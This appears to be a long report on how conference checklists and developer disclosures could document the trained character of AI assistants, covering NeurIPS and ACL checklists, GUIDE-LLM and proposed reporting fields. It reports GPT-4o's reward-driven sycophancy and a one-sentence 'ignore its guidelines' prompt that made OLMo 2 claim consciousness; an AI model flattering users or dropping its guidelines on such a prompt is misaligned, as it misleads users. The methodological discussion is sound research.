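For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS has 16 questions, which authors answer with "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and a justification of one or two sentences. It rejects papers without the checklist and publishes the answers with accepted papers. Four of the questions bear on models:

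- **Question 4** covers the information that others need to reproduce the main results. If the paper's contribution is a new closed model, other researchers should still have some way to reproduce or verify the results.
- **Question 6** covers "all the training and test details" that readers need to understand the results. The examples are data splits, hyperparameters and the type of optimizer.
- **Question 12** covers existing models, data and code. Authors credit the creators and state the version and the terms of use. If they can't find the licence or terms online, NeurIPS encourages them to contact the creators.
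- **Question 13** covers new models and data, which authors should document with a structured template that includes details about training.

ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system shared by the ACL conferences, uses a checklist of 18 questions in five lettered groups. Authors state which version of a model they used (B1) and whether they documented it (B5). The guidance links to Hugging Face's model cards as one way to document a model. Authors who answer "No" must explain why or supply the missing information.

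In question C1, ACL Rolling Review asks authors to report the number of parameters in every model they use, even a well-known one, because size affects performance and readers shouldn't have to look it up. This is a useful precedent for reporting facts about someone else's model so that readers can interpret the results. The same reasoning applies to character training, which can change questionnaire scores as much as size can, but neither checklist has a question about it.

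### A personality questionnaire, item by item

Suppose a team gives a Big Five personality questionnaire to a closed assistant, one whose weights only the developer has, through its API, the interface that programs use to send it prompts. The team runs the questionnaire 50 times with different wordings on both the current and previous versions, and finds that the newer version's answers score lower on neuroticism. The team concludes that assistants become more emotionally stable as they get more capable.

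The table shows how this team could truthfully answer both checklists.

| Subject | NeurIPS | ACL | The team's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims match the results | 1 | – | Yes, in the team's view |
| Limitations | 2 | A1 | Yes: one questionnaire, one language, two versions |
| Proofs | 3 | – | N/A |
| Enough detail to reproduce the results | 4 | C2 | Yes: prompts, settings, dates and scoring rules |
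| Data, code and software packages | 5 | C4 | Yes: scripts, package versions and every answer |
| Training and test details | 6 | C2 | Yes: all test details, and the team trained nothing |
| Statistics | 7 | C3 | Yes: error bars from the 50 runs |
| Computing resources and model size | 8 | C1 | Partly: number and cost of API calls, but not the hardware or the number of parameters |
| Ethics, risks and effects on society | 9, 10 | A2 | Yes |
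| Safeguards for risky releases | 11 | – | N/A |
| Creators, versions, terms and intended use of existing assets | 12 | B1–B3 | Yes: for the questionnaire and both versions of the assistant |
| Personal data and offensive content | – | B4 | Yes: the team checked and found none |
| Documentation and size of the data | 13 | B5, B6 | Yes: for the collected answers, with a link to the system cards |
| Human participants | 14, 15 | D1–D5 | N/A |
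| Use of language models in the work | 16 | E1 | Yes: the paper describes it |

The team can't report only the hardware and the number of parameters, which the developer doesn't publish. Both checklists accept a "No" with a proper justification, so the team can pass without saying how the developer trained the assistant's character. If the developer had trained the newer version to be resilient, as Anthropic says it often does with Claude, the team's conclusion would have no support, and readers couldn't tell that from the completed checklist.

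A careful reviewer could still object under the existing questions. Under question 2, for example, authors should point out strong assumptions, and the team assumes that nobody trained the assistant to score low on neuroticism. But the guidance's examples are about statistical independence, blurry photographs and technical jargon, so a team that had never heard of character training would be unlikely to think of it.

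Question 6 is more ambiguous. Read literally, it covers all training details that readers need to understand the results, so the team should answer "No" because it doesn't know how the developer trained the assistant. But the examples all describe training that authors do themselves, so a team that trained nothing can answer "Yes" in good faith. NeurIPS could settle this by adding a sentence to its guidance saying that the question includes training by others when the model is the object of study.

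### The facts belong to the developer

Clearer guidance would show that information about training is missing but wouldn't supply it, because a conference can reject a paper but can't make a company that submitted nothing disclose anything. If the developer presented the assistant at NeurIPS as its own contribution, question 13 would call for details about training. But developers usually release assistants with a system card, outside any conference's rules, so the assistants count as existing assets for everyone who studies them. NeurIPS requires credit, a version and a licence for existing assets.

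The NeurIPS code submission guidelines allow code to depend on closed libraries, such as commercial solvers and simulators, provided these don't contain the algorithm that the authors claim as their contribution. This exception makes sense for tools, since readers can usually judge a result without knowing how a solver works inside. The closed assistant in the questionnaire study is the object of study, rather than the team's contribution or just a tool, and neither checklist has a category for objects of study.

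People who make something often know more about it than they write down. Pineau and colleagues cite an attempt to replicate the results of 255 machine learning papers, in which 85% of the results could be reproduced when the original authors helped and 4% when they didn't respond. Authors with solid results may have been more willing to help, so their help probably explains only part of the difference. A psychologist with a question about a closed assistant also depends on its developer for help. NeurIPS advises researchers to contact an asset's creators about licences and could extend that advice to questions about training, although developers would be free not to reply.

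### An "undisclosed" answer or an open comparison

While developers keep most of these facts private, checklists could help by requiring authors to state explicitly that the developer has not disclosed how it trained the model's character, or to test an open model with a known training history alongside the closed one.

The current NeurIPS checklist can't clearly record that a developer hasn't disclosed something, because "N/A" means either that a question is not applicable or that the information is not available. A psychologist who couldn't find out how a developer trained an assistant would give the same answer as a mathematician whose paper involves no model. A separate answer, "not disclosed by the developer", would distinguish the two cases. Authors who chose it would name the documents they searched and the date they searched them.

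Answering this takes some reading, and authors can get it wrong. Anthropic's statements about character training, for example, are scattered over several kinds of document, so an author could search the obvious places and still report wrongly that the developer had disclosed nothing. Reviewers who knew of the document the author missed could correct the answer, since the search would be on record.

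The answer also adds no facts about the model. The team with the questionnaire still wouldn't know why the newer assistant scored lower. But it would have to admit that, and it would then be hard to attribute the lower score to greater capability elsewhere in the paper. The remaining finding, that the newer version describes itself as calmer, would still be worth publishing. Over many papers, the answers would also show which developers don't give researchers the facts they need.

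The team could gather new evidence by giving its questionnaire to an open model, Ai2's OLMo 2, as a base model and again after each stage of post-training. If neuroticism fell after fine-tuning, that would indicate that training can lower it without a change in model size. This would weaken the argument from capability, but it wouldn't show what happened to the closed assistant, because Plisiecki and colleagues found that post-training can shift such answers in either direction. Most comparisons of this kind would also rely on Ai2's models, because few other developers release a checkpoint after each stage.

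Han and colleagues repeated the questionnaire 27 times. Doing the same with OLMo 2's base model and its three post-trained versions would take 108 runs, which can be done at little computing cost with a one-billion-parameter model. A model more comparable to a commercial assistant would be far larger and need expensive hardware. The team would also have to handle weights and chat templates and get usable answers from a base model that was never trained to fill in forms, and many psychologists have no engineer to help with this.

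Requiring every paper to include the comparison would therefore exclude some researchers and add little to papers that only describe how an assistant answers. The comparison is better suited to papers that make a claim about where a trait came from. Answering "not disclosed" takes little enough effort for every study of a model's character.

### Guidelines from behavioural science and medicine

The closest existing guideline is GUIDE-LLM, which Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2026 as *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. It is designed for both studies that use language models as tools and studies of the models themselves. Unlike a model card, it records what researchers did with a model.

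Experts chose the checklist's items by a Delphi process, voting in several rounds. The first round cut the list from 29 candidates to 22. In the second, 80 experts voted on each item, and the 14 with more than two thirds of the votes went into the checklist. Several of these would improve any study of a persona. Authors using the checklist report the exact version of the model and the date of access, which all 80 experts supported. They also report the prompts, the system-wide instructions, whether they used an API or a web page, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations.

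The item on system-wide instructions in version 1.1 of *GUIDE-LLM* slightly overstates what researchers can see. The form's explanatory notes describe these instructions as often invisible but accessible through the API. Researchers can see the instructions they send themselves, but the developer may add hidden ones, as OpenAI reserves the right to do. For a closed assistant, the accurate answer is therefore often "none that we know of".

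Another item, "Customization", comes close to covering character training. Its explanation mentions post-training methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the item covers changes to the researchers' own setup. A team that sent its questionnaire to an unmodified assistant would have nothing to describe. It might tick the first box, "Base model", to show that it had changed nothing, and so record a heavily post-trained assistant as a base model.

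The most relevant question is in the optional part of the form, under the reasons for choosing a model. Authors consider whether anyone outside the company knows the training data and objective and, if not, what this means for interpreting the results. Adding the word "character" would make this nearly the question that model psychology needs.

The item that covers training is optional because it received 43 of the 80 votes and needed 54. The vote is weak evidence of how important the experts consider training, because the item also covers performance, cost, ethics and ease of use. Several experts told Feuerriegel and colleagues informally that they had voted against items they valued because these didn't apply to every study. That is a good reason to make an item optional in a general checklist, since someone who uses a model to sort newspaper articles by topic has little need to know how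 its character was trained. Comparison with other models or methods received 39 votes and is also optional. Reporting the risk that the model saw the test materials in training is optional too, although that risk is considerable for published personality questionnaires.

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) provides a longer checklist for biomedical research, with 19 main items and 50 subitems. According to Feuerriegel and colleagues, these cover model versions, fine-tuning, patient populations and the model's place in a course of treatment. Only the first two are relevant to a study of character. The modular format may be the most useful part to borrow. Authors complete the modules that fit their type of study, so a module on the origin of a model's character could apply only when the model is the object of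 study. GUIDE-LLM could also use modules, since Feuerriegel and colleagues expect some disciplines to need extensions.

Research on fairness suggests further items to record. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, tested one open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for stereotypes about men and women of two religions. Stereotyped words exceeded a 5% threshold for all four groups when the model continued a story, but for none when it wrote a personnel memo. Their proposed "Fairness Cards" would therefore record the kinds of prompt, the safety layers and default instructions around the model, and the treatment of refusals. A personality study also needs to record how it handles refusals. If an assistant declines to answer questions about fear and the team leaves those questions out, the average covers only the questions that the developer's training allowed the assistant to answer.

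### Personas in another sense

*Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) includes a checklist for personas, but most of it covers synthetic personas rather than the assistant's own default character. The paper reviews 63 papers from leading conferences that use synthetic personas. These are invented profiles of people, such as "I am a woman. I have 2 kids", which researchers put into a prompt to see how a model adapts to a user or plays a role.

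The review found that 43% of the papers aimed to represent an undefined general population and only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative. In 60%, the interaction did not resemble normal use of a language model. The resulting checklist covers the application, the population, the data source, ecological validity (how well an experiment resembles real conditions), reproducibility and generalizability. The table shows how the checklist's main criteria would apply to an assistant's own persona.

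| Criterion in *Whose Personae?* | Use for an assistant's own persona |
|---|---|
| How the researchers constructed the personas | Carries over: how the developer trained the character |
| Whether they reused existing datasets | Carries over: which data or other models supplied the examples |
| Whether the full dataset and documentation are available | Carries over, but only the developer can answer |
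| Whether the experiment resembles real conversations | Carries over: few users hand an assistant a questionnaire |
| Target population and demographic attributes | Different sense: an assistant's character doesn't represent a group of people |
| Whether the personas are representative | Different sense, for the same reason |

None of the criteria covers the training of the model that plays the personas, which may be a gap even for this kind of research. Batzner and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that some personas are easier to evoke in one model than in another. The developer's character training could be one reason, because a persona prompt is given to a model that training has already shaped.

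The two meanings of "persona" could also confuse authors filling in a checklist. Batzner and colleagues found their 63 papers by searching for that word. If a conference asked authors to document "the persona of the model", many would reasonably paste in the role description from their prompt. Asking about "the default character that the developer trained" would avoid this.

Disclosure can also be patchy where no company secrets are involved, as in papers that use synthetic personas. Researchers usually wrote or selected these personas themselves and could publish all of them. Yet about a fifth of the papers linked to no supplementary material, and some repositories contained only a few examples.

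### How carefully authors answer

Adding a question does little good if authors fill in the form without thinking. EMNLP, one of the ACL conferences, published the checklists of all papers it accepted in 2025. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, examined 73,922 responses from 3,214 papers. In 6% of the checklists, the answers contradicted each other. For instance, an author might say that the study used no existing data or models, then say that the paper cites their creators. In the main track, 44.9% of the explanations for a "No" were empty, very brief or otherwise poor.

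Authors also have a motive to answer "Yes". Magnusson and colleagues found that papers with more "Yes" answers had a higher acceptance rate. Better papers may warrant more "Yes" answers, but an author who knows the pattern could conclude that answering "Yes" improves the chance of acceptance. According to Jinnath and Zhao, the same study found that some authors gave the same answer to every question.

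The figure for poor explanations matters most here, because "not disclosed by the developer" would count as one. It may overstate carelessness, though, since a brief answer can be complete. "The developer does not publish the number of parameters" is all anyone can say in reply to question C1. Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count, which would make authors pad such a sentence. Requiring the name and date of each document searched would be more useful, because a reviewer can check them.

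When designing GUIDE-LLM, Feuerriegel and colleagues accepted that authors can game any checklist, but they report from their own supervising and reviewing that papers often omit even the exact model version or the prompts. A short reminder can correct such oversights, even if it can't make authors more careful in general. Their experts repeatedly asked for a concise form, so space for additional questions is limited.

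NeurIPS enforced its requirements more strictly in its 2026 track for evaluations and datasets. It required a machine-readable description of every new dataset, checked submissions for it and rejected those that clearly failed the check. Anyone who submitted an analytical paper without its code had to explain why. Reviewers then judged whether they could assess the paper's claims without the code, and the paper could fail if they could not.

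The same test would suit missing facts about character training, with reviewers deciding whether the paper's conclusions hold without them. The questionnaire team's scores would pass, but its explanation for them would fail. Applying this test takes longer than reading a row of ticks, and some reviewers may not do it. At NeurIPS in 2019, reviewers reported 5,298 times that a submission came with code, and 2,255 times that they had looked at it.

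## Which reporting fields developers could realistically fill in

Reviewers can make authors admit that they don't know how a developer trained an assistant's character, but only the developer can provide that information. Whether it does depends partly on what the answer would reveal. A company that has spent months balancing its training rewards has good reason to keep the reward weights secret. It has much less reason to hide that it trained the assistant to be calm, and that fact matters far more to a psychologist.

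### Why developers keep quiet

Companies rarely explain why they don't publish more. When reporting on the GPT-4o update of April 2025, the technology news site The Decoder recalled that OpenAI had said it wanted to share more about how its models' behaviour changes, but lacked research methods for tracking and communicating subtle improvements at scale. Lambert had made a similar guess in Interconnects. The lack of methods is a fair reason for not publishing measurements of a persona, but it doesn't explain leaving out what the company did, because a training team knows which data and rewards it added even when it can't measure their effects.

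Four more reasons seem plausible: competition, manipulation, lawsuits over data, and the risk that later models learn from what a company publishes. However, there is little evidence that these reasons drive companies' decisions.

A post-training recipe consists mostly of details, such as the prompts that generate the data, the size of each dataset and the weight of each reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) shows that a company can explain a lot about its training without disclosing them. OpenAI fine-tunes a pretrained model on ideal answers, then applies reinforcement learning with rewards that reflect, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. OpenAI says that the choice of rewards and their relative weights shape the final behaviour, but it doesn't give the weights, and a competitor could build very little from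 this description.

Secrecy also does little to protect the character itself. Anyone with access to an assistant can collect its answers and train another model to imitate them, much as Maiya and colleagues' small models learned personas from a larger model's answers. The developer's advantage is knowing how to produce a character cheaply and reliably, and saying that it trained for a trait reveals little about how it did so.

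Knowing how a developer trained a persona might help users manipulate the model into dropping it, but this risk is harder to assess. When Šekrst got OLMo 2's assistant to claim consciousness, one sentence telling it to ignore its guidelines was usually enough, and writing that sentence took no knowledge of the training. An attacker with the training examples or the scoring rules might do better, so those are worth protecting. Disclosing that a model was trained to express uncertainty about consciousness would help an attacker much less, because anyone can see that uncertainty by asking the model a few times.

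Training data in general carries legal risk. Anthropic settled one copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion, as Wan and colleagues note. Persona data is often safer because the company's own staff or models may have written it. It is riskier if it includes users' conversations, which raise privacy questions, or text from another company's model, whose terms may restrict such use. A developer can name the kind of source without naming the supplier.

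The last reason applies to personas more than to most other facts. In the Pangolin experiment, a model learned to behave as documents described it. If a developer publishes that it trained an assistant to deny having feelings, later models may read this and learn that assistants deny feelings because companies train them to. A short form would add little to the long specifications already online, though. In Šekrst's trace, several hundred uses of the chatbot formula in the pretraining data didn't make it the default in a small model, but larger models might learn from fewer mentions. Developers can also filter their own data, as OpenAI did with creature words after it found the source of the goblins, but they can't filter a competitor's. The concern is strongest when developers publish raw material, such as 1,200 dialogues like Hao and Ho's, rather than a sentence describing it, because the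 dialogues would put training examples on the web.

All four reasons apply most strongly to amounts, exact wording and reward weights, and much less to whether a kind of training took place, at which stage, and with what aim.

### Precedent as a test

A reporting field is probably realistic if a frontier developer has already published an equivalent fact, because at least one company has then accepted the competitive and legal risks of disclosing it. This is a better test than whether outsiders consider the disclosure harmless, since they don't bear those risks.

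The test is biased because OpenAI's most detailed accounts, of the flattery and of the goblins, described behaviour that users had already noticed and the company wanted to remove. A company may be less willing to describe a trait it likes and plans to keep, so precedents from ordinary releases are stronger evidence. One example is Anthropic's statement in the Mythos Preview card that it often trains emotional security directly.

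With this test, a field can have one of four grades:

- Public now: a frontier developer has published the fact in enough detail for researchers to use.
- Public in coarse form: a frontier developer has published a category or a direction, without amounts or wording.
- Confidential: no frontier developer has published the fact, but one could show it to a regulator or auditor.
- Unlikely: disclosure would mean handing over something that the developer sells or closely protects.

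Several published proposals are related, but none has fields for how a model got its character. Toma and colleagues list earlier suggestions to add model versions and attribution to documentation standards, and one by Zainyte and colleagues to record decision provenance, or how decisions about a system came about. *What You Prompt is What You Get* (2026) proposes "prompt cards", which add the context and structure of a prompt to the usual sections of a model card but drop the section on training data. The Persona Transparency Checklist by Batzner and colleagues concerns invented user profiles. The nine fields below draw on the experiments and disclosures described so far, and nobody has yet tried them together.

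The Fairness Cards of Vladimirova and colleagues are a clearer precedent for different levels of disclosure. Under their scheme, an academic paper needs only a light card with the model version, prompts, sampling settings, treatment of refusals and scoring. A commercial system's card also covers the safety layers around the model, its intended use and the plan for monitoring it after release. If a company can't release some of its evaluation data, it states what it is withholding and why, and offers a substitute such as aggregate statistics.

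Vladimirova and colleagues' worked example is a partly redacted card for an invented product, ToyChat-1.0. The card gives the underlying model's approximate size but hides its real name. It quotes part of the system prompt and lists three layers that affect the answers, including a generator of refusal messages, but doesn't explain how the generator works. Because the company is invented, the example shows that such a card can be written, but not that a real company would publish one. Vladimirova and colleagues also concede that developers can game the cards, and that unannounced changes behind an API can make the cards out of date.

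Fairness Cards differ depending on who makes the claim. The detail reported about a persona could also depend on who reads it. Under the EU Code, for example, the AI Office already sees more than the public does. The grades in the table apply to the public version of each field.

| Field | Grade | What the developer could keep private |
|---|---|---|
| Character training and its stages | Public now | Amounts of training, reward weights |
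| Governing text | Public now | Detailed internal policies |
| Version of the text and checkpoints trained on it | Public in coarse form | Drafts and experimental models |
| Trained answers about the self | Public in coarse form | Example conversations, scoring rules |
| Kind of data source | Public in coarse form | Suppliers, names of other models |
| Density of first-person self-descriptions | Confidential | Exact rates and the data itself |
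| Default prompts and personality presets | Public now | Instructions that would help an attacker |
| Log of persona changes | Public in coarse form | Small adjustments, reward weights |
| Access to earlier checkpoints | Unlikely | The weights |

### Training stages and the governing text

The most basic entry states whether the developer deliberately trained the assistant's character and, if so, at which stages. Researchers could use it to decide which comparisons to make. For example, if character training took place only during reinforcement learning, it can't explain a trait that was already present after supervised fine-tuning. The entry takes almost no effort to write, since the people who ran the training know the answer.

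Anthropic set a precedent by stating that Claude 3 was the first model for which it added character training to its alignment fine-tuning. The statement, which Interconnects reproduces, names curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness among the traits the company wanted. *Teaching Claude Why* later gave the order of the stages. The grade is therefore "public now", provided that the field covers the names of the stages but not their length.

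A "no" would mean only that the developer didn't aim for a character. Ordinary instruction data can still produce one, as in OLMo 2, so the entry should also list any other stage that the developer knows changed the persona.

OpenAI and Anthropic already publish governing texts, so developers could realistically fill in a field for the text too. What they don't provide is a link between each dated version and the checkpoints trained on it. With that link, a researcher comparing two Claude models could tell whether they were trained under the same text. Anthropic came close to providing one when Askell confirmed that the company had used the soul document to train Claude Opus 4.5, but only after a user had extracted the document.

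This field could be awkward to fill in if the text changed during training, but a developer could list every version used or give the first and last dates. A developer that keeps a text private could still publish its version label, so outsiders could see that two models shared a text even if they couldn't read it. The link is graded "public in coarse form" because there are no routine precedents for reporting it.

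### Trained answers about the self

For a study of self-reports, the most useful field records whether the developer trained the model's answers about consciousness, feelings and preferences, and what it trained the model to say. Each subject needs its own entry, because a developer might train a model to be uncertain about consciousness, deny having feelings and speak freely about which tasks it prefers. Each entry needs options such as affirm, deny, express uncertainty, decline to answer or no specific training. Hao and Ho's results are a reason to add entries for shutdown and the meaning of "I".

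It also matters why the model gave that answer. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems* (Perez and Long, 2023) describes language models' self-reports as spurious because the model may be imitating human statements in its training data, following incentives from human feedback, or obeying explicit instructions. Developers could tick the causes they know apply. A researcher can test for an instruction by changing the prompt, if the developer allows it, but this doesn't undo what the model learned from feedback.

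Without this field, outsiders infer a model's training from its behaviour. To put pressure on model developers, DeTure's *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) ranks 115 models by how often they deny having experiences. According to Šekrst, the ranking is based on 4,595 conversations, about 40 per model, in which the model states preferences, chooses a creative prompt and answers a survey about experience. DeTure argues that the denials come from training and make models' reports about themselves unreliable.

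The ranking can show that a model makes denials, but not whether its developer wanted them or the model copied them from uncleaned conversations with older assistants. The field would distinguish these cases, which matters because a developer who disliked the denials would need to change a training target in the first and filter data in the second.

A ranking like this also makes honest answers riskier for companies. Critics can quote a company that admits to training denials, and a company that trains its model to be uncertain may be suspected of wanting the product to seem alive. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed their intentions on consciousness, and Anthropic has said that it trains emotional traits directly. Developers could therefore realistically report only the direction of the training, and would probably keep the example conversations private.

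A completed field can show that an answer was a training target, but not whether the answer is true, which some users will also want to know. PRISM's *The Role of Transparency in Detecting AI Consciousness* argues that anyone who attributes feelings to an AI system, or denies that it has them, needs to know about its architecture, training and design intentions. It also warns that even perfect transparency would probably not bring certainty, because no theory of consciousness is generally accepted.

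### Where the data came from and how dense it was

The data sources field covers who or what wrote the examples that shaped the persona: employees, contractors, users, the developer's own models or another company's models. A model that learns from another model's answers may pick up that model's manner. If two assistants from different companies share a verbal habit, the habit may come from a common source, and researchers should rule that out before treating it as a general property of language models.

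OpenAI has twice disclosed what kinds of sources its fine-tuning data came from. In its account of the flattery, OpenAI says that its fine-tuning answers come from "humans or existing models", without saying whose models. In the goblin account, it adds that some of the model's own outputs during reinforcement learning later became fine-tuning data. Developers could realistically report categories like these, but naming an outside model could reveal a supplier or start a dispute over terms of use, so the grade is "public in coarse form".

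Density, the number of times a self-description occurs per billion tokens, is the hardest data field to fill in. It reveals little about the recipe, since a rate doesn't show how large the dataset is.

A developer could report only the order of magnitude of a phrase's rate. Šekrst had to estimate the number of tokens in OLMo 2's instruction mixture from its character count. At an assumed 3.6 to 4.4 characters per token, "as an AI language model" appears between 2,398 and 2,931 times per billion tokens. Both figures fall between 1,000 and 10,000, while the rate in the pretraining data is below one per billion, so even a form with such broad bands would have shown the contrast.

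The choice of phrase matters much more than the precision. In the same instruction mixture, "as an AI, I" occurs 6,837 times per billion tokens and "I am a language model" only 41 times. Developers who picked their own phrases could make the same data look full of AI self-references or nearly free of them, so they would all have to use one published list.

Even a fixed list would miss some examples, such as Hao and Ho's dialogues about what "I" refers to, which need not contain any standard chatbot phrase. Matches can also mislead, as OpenAI found when it searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data for creatures. Mentions of goblins, raccoons and pigeons were signs of the habit, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A developer would therefore have to read a sample of the matches or have a model classify them, which takes more work than a text search.

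OpenAI's search shows that a frontier developer can inspect its data this way. But OpenAI reported only that it found "many" examples, and no frontier developer appears to have published a density. Under the precedent test, the field is confidential for now, although reporting density in broad bands would make it one of the easier fields to move to the public form later.

### Prompts and presets

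Developers could realistically report their default prompts, since some companies already publish theirs. They would give the dated text for each product and list any personality presets that users can choose. A researcher could then repeat a test with and without the prompt, or at least know which instructions might explain a difference in results.

OpenAI has set two precedents for disclosing prompts. Its goblin account quotes much of the prompt for the Nerdy personality. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that in the same week, OpenAI released code for its programming assistant Codex that made GPT-5.5's system prompt public, including an instruction against goblins that appeared twice. OpenAI then published a command that let users start Codex without that instruction. It evidently didn't regard the prompt as a secret, at least for this product.

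Presets need their own entry because they can change what people see in a product without any change to the underlying model. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and the share of GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers that mentioned goblins fell as a result. A researcher who compared ChatGPT conversations from February and April could have mistaken this drop for a change in the weights.

Developers can also train a model to follow a preset. The goblins came from the reward used to train the Nerdy personality, so researchers who saw only its prompt would have identified the wrong cause. The form should therefore state, for each preset, whether the developer trained the model to follow it.

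### The GPT-4o rollback and the change log

A log of persona changes would record what a developer altered between two versions of an assistant. The flattery episode of April 2025 shows why a product name and a month can't replace such a log. According to OpenAI, the company had by then released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, each focused on personality and helpfulness and each with new post-training, and all five kept the same name.

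The dates in OpenAI's account allow a reconstruction of what users were talking to in the week of the rollback:

| Date in April 2025 | Model that ChatGPT users reached as "GPT-4o" |
|---|---|
| Until Thursday 24 | Earlier version |
| Thursday 24 to Friday 25 | Earlier or updated version, as the update spread |
| Friday 25 to Sunday 27 | Updated version |
| Late Sunday 27 to Monday 28 | Updated version with a changed system prompt |
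| Monday 28 to Tuesday 29 | Updated or earlier version, during the rollback |
| After the rollback | Earlier version |

Suppose a psychologist tested GPT-4o's agreeableness on Wednesday 23 April, on Saturday and again on the following Wednesday. The scores might jump and then return to where they began. If the psychologist knew only the product name, they could report that the model's personality is unstable, even though the measurements came from two different sets of weights. Readers still can't reconstruct the full history, because OpenAI didn't state whether it kept Sunday's system prompt change after the rollback.

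Using the API wouldn't necessarily have helped. The Decoder reported that the name "chatgpt-4o-latest" still pointed to the most recent ChatGPT model, and that OpenAI offered the GPT-4.1 models to developers who wanted a more stable option.

On the day of the update, a log of observed changes in character would have been empty or would have contained something reassuring, because OpenAI didn't know that the model had become sycophantic. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance. It later admitted that it had included too little information in its release notes.

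OpenAI knew what it had changed. The update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, adds that the company had adjusted the default personality to make it feel more intuitive. OpenAI could have logged all this in two sentences on 24 April. Researchers who saw more flattery that weekend would then have had a likely cause to test, since people may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them.

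OpenAI's early assessment of the cause was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Nobody could have worked this out from a two-sentence entry, but it would have given outsiders a much better idea of where to look than they had.

For this reason, the log should record changes to what goes into training as well as changes in the resulting persona. Recording training changes also answers OpenAI's complaint about missing research methods, because developers don't need a new method to note that they added a reward. A complete list would be long, since OpenAI combines many minor adjustments into each update, and it would reveal a good deal about the recipe. But logging only the changes that the developer considers relevant to the persona would be too narrow, since a reward meant for one optional personality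 produced the goblins. A workable compromise would be to log when a kind of reward or data is added or removed.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and to explain their known limitations. That promise and the two accounts of what went wrong are good precedents for a coarse log. They don't cover changes that a company fails to notice, and such changes can last. OpenAI first saw the goblins clearly in November 2025 and published its explanation at the end of April 2026. Developers should therefore be able to correct old entries and show the date of each correction, so that readers of earlier studies can see what the researchers couldn't have known.

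### Earlier checkpoints

The last field lists which earlier versions still exist and who can use them. With access to a base model and the checkpoint after each training stage, researchers could do for a commercial assistant what Šekrst did for OLMo 2, and a written entry cannot fully replace this access.

Developers can keep old versions of their models. OpenAI had kept GPT-4o's earlier version and completed its rollback in about a day. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of models it retires, as Šekrst notes. But a stored checkpoint helps outsiders only if the developer lets them run it, which means paying for hardware and maintaining old software for few users. A base model or one with reduced safety training can also comply with harmful requests that the released assistant would refuse.

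Public access to the intermediate checkpoints of a closed assistant therefore gets the grade "unlikely". An auditor might get supervised access, and former public releases would be easiest to share because people have already used them. Either way, developers could realistically fill in the written entry. Writing "Kept, no outside access" places no burden on the developer, and a researcher who reads it learns that the comparison remains possible in principle.

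### Why "withheld" differs from "no"

A form that asks whether a developer trained its model's answers about consciousness could offer "withheld" as well as "yes" and "no", so that a company can keep the answer private without misleading anyone. If the form offers only "yes" and "no", a company that did this training but wants to keep it private can lie or leave the field blank, and many readers will take a blank for a "no". A researcher who then finds that the assistant hedges about consciousness may conclude that the hedging emerged by itself.

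A "withheld" option works only if developers use it consistently. If a developer writes "no" whenever it did nothing and "withheld" whenever it did something, readers will learn that "withheld" means "yes". A developer who wants to protect a field has to withhold it for every model, including those where the true answer is "no". Researchers should treat "withheld" as missing information and avoid guessing the answer from it.

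"Not known" has to be a separate answer too. When GPT-5.5's training began, OpenAI hadn't yet found out that its reward favoured goblins. A developer that hasn't searched its data for self-descriptions can't truthfully say there are none, so "no" should mean somebody checked. A field can also not apply, for instance when an assistant has no presets. On the GUIDE-LLM form, which *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reproduces, authors can mark only such items "N/A" and are invited to add a reason.

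Developers who withhold an answer should also give a reason. The Fairness Cards allow for legal, contractual, consent and safety constraints on releasing data. A persona form would have to add competition, which is probably the most common reason. A short list of reasons would be enough, and readers could check over several releases whether a company's reasons fit the fields it withholds. They might question, for example, a company that cited safety for withholding the date of a specification.

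### The form filled in twice

The table shows the form filled in for two assistants. The entries for the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 Instruct follow Šekrst's trace of the published checkpoints and data, and Ai2 might answer some of them differently. Ferrow 3 and its developer are invented, and the developer is a closed one that wants to disclose as little as it reasonably can.

| Field | OLMo 2 Instruct | Ferrow 3 |
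|---|---|---|
| Character training and its stages | Persona changed in supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization; whether Ai2 aimed at a character: not known | Yes, in supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Governing text, version and checkpoints | Not known; no instruction to express uncertainty about consciousness | Behaviour guide, version 4, for Ferrow 3 and Ferrow 3 Mini; text withheld (competition) |
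| Trained answers: consciousness | The assistant mostly denies it when asked plainly; intended answer not known | Yes, towards uncertainty |
| Trained answers: feelings | Fine-tuning data includes "I don't have feelings" | Yes, towards denial |
| Trained answers: preferences and opinions | Fine-tuning data includes "I don't have personal opinions" | No specific training |
| Trained answers: shutdown and the meaning of "I" | Not known | Withheld (competition) |
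| Kind of data source | Published mixture of example conversations, adapted from an earlier project, Tülu 3; published preference data | Employees, user ratings and the developer's own models |
| Density of "as an AI language model" per billion tokens | Fine-tuning and preference data: 1,000 to 10,000 each; pretraining data: below 1 | Withheld (competition); open to auditors |
| Default prompts and presets | Chat template published; default system prompt and presets: not known | Web prompt published; presets "Brief" and "Playful", the latter with its own reward |
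| Changes since the previous version | No persona log known; readers can compare the stages | New reward from user ratings; warmer manner intended |
| Earlier checkpoints | Public: base model during training and after each later stage | Kept; no outside access |

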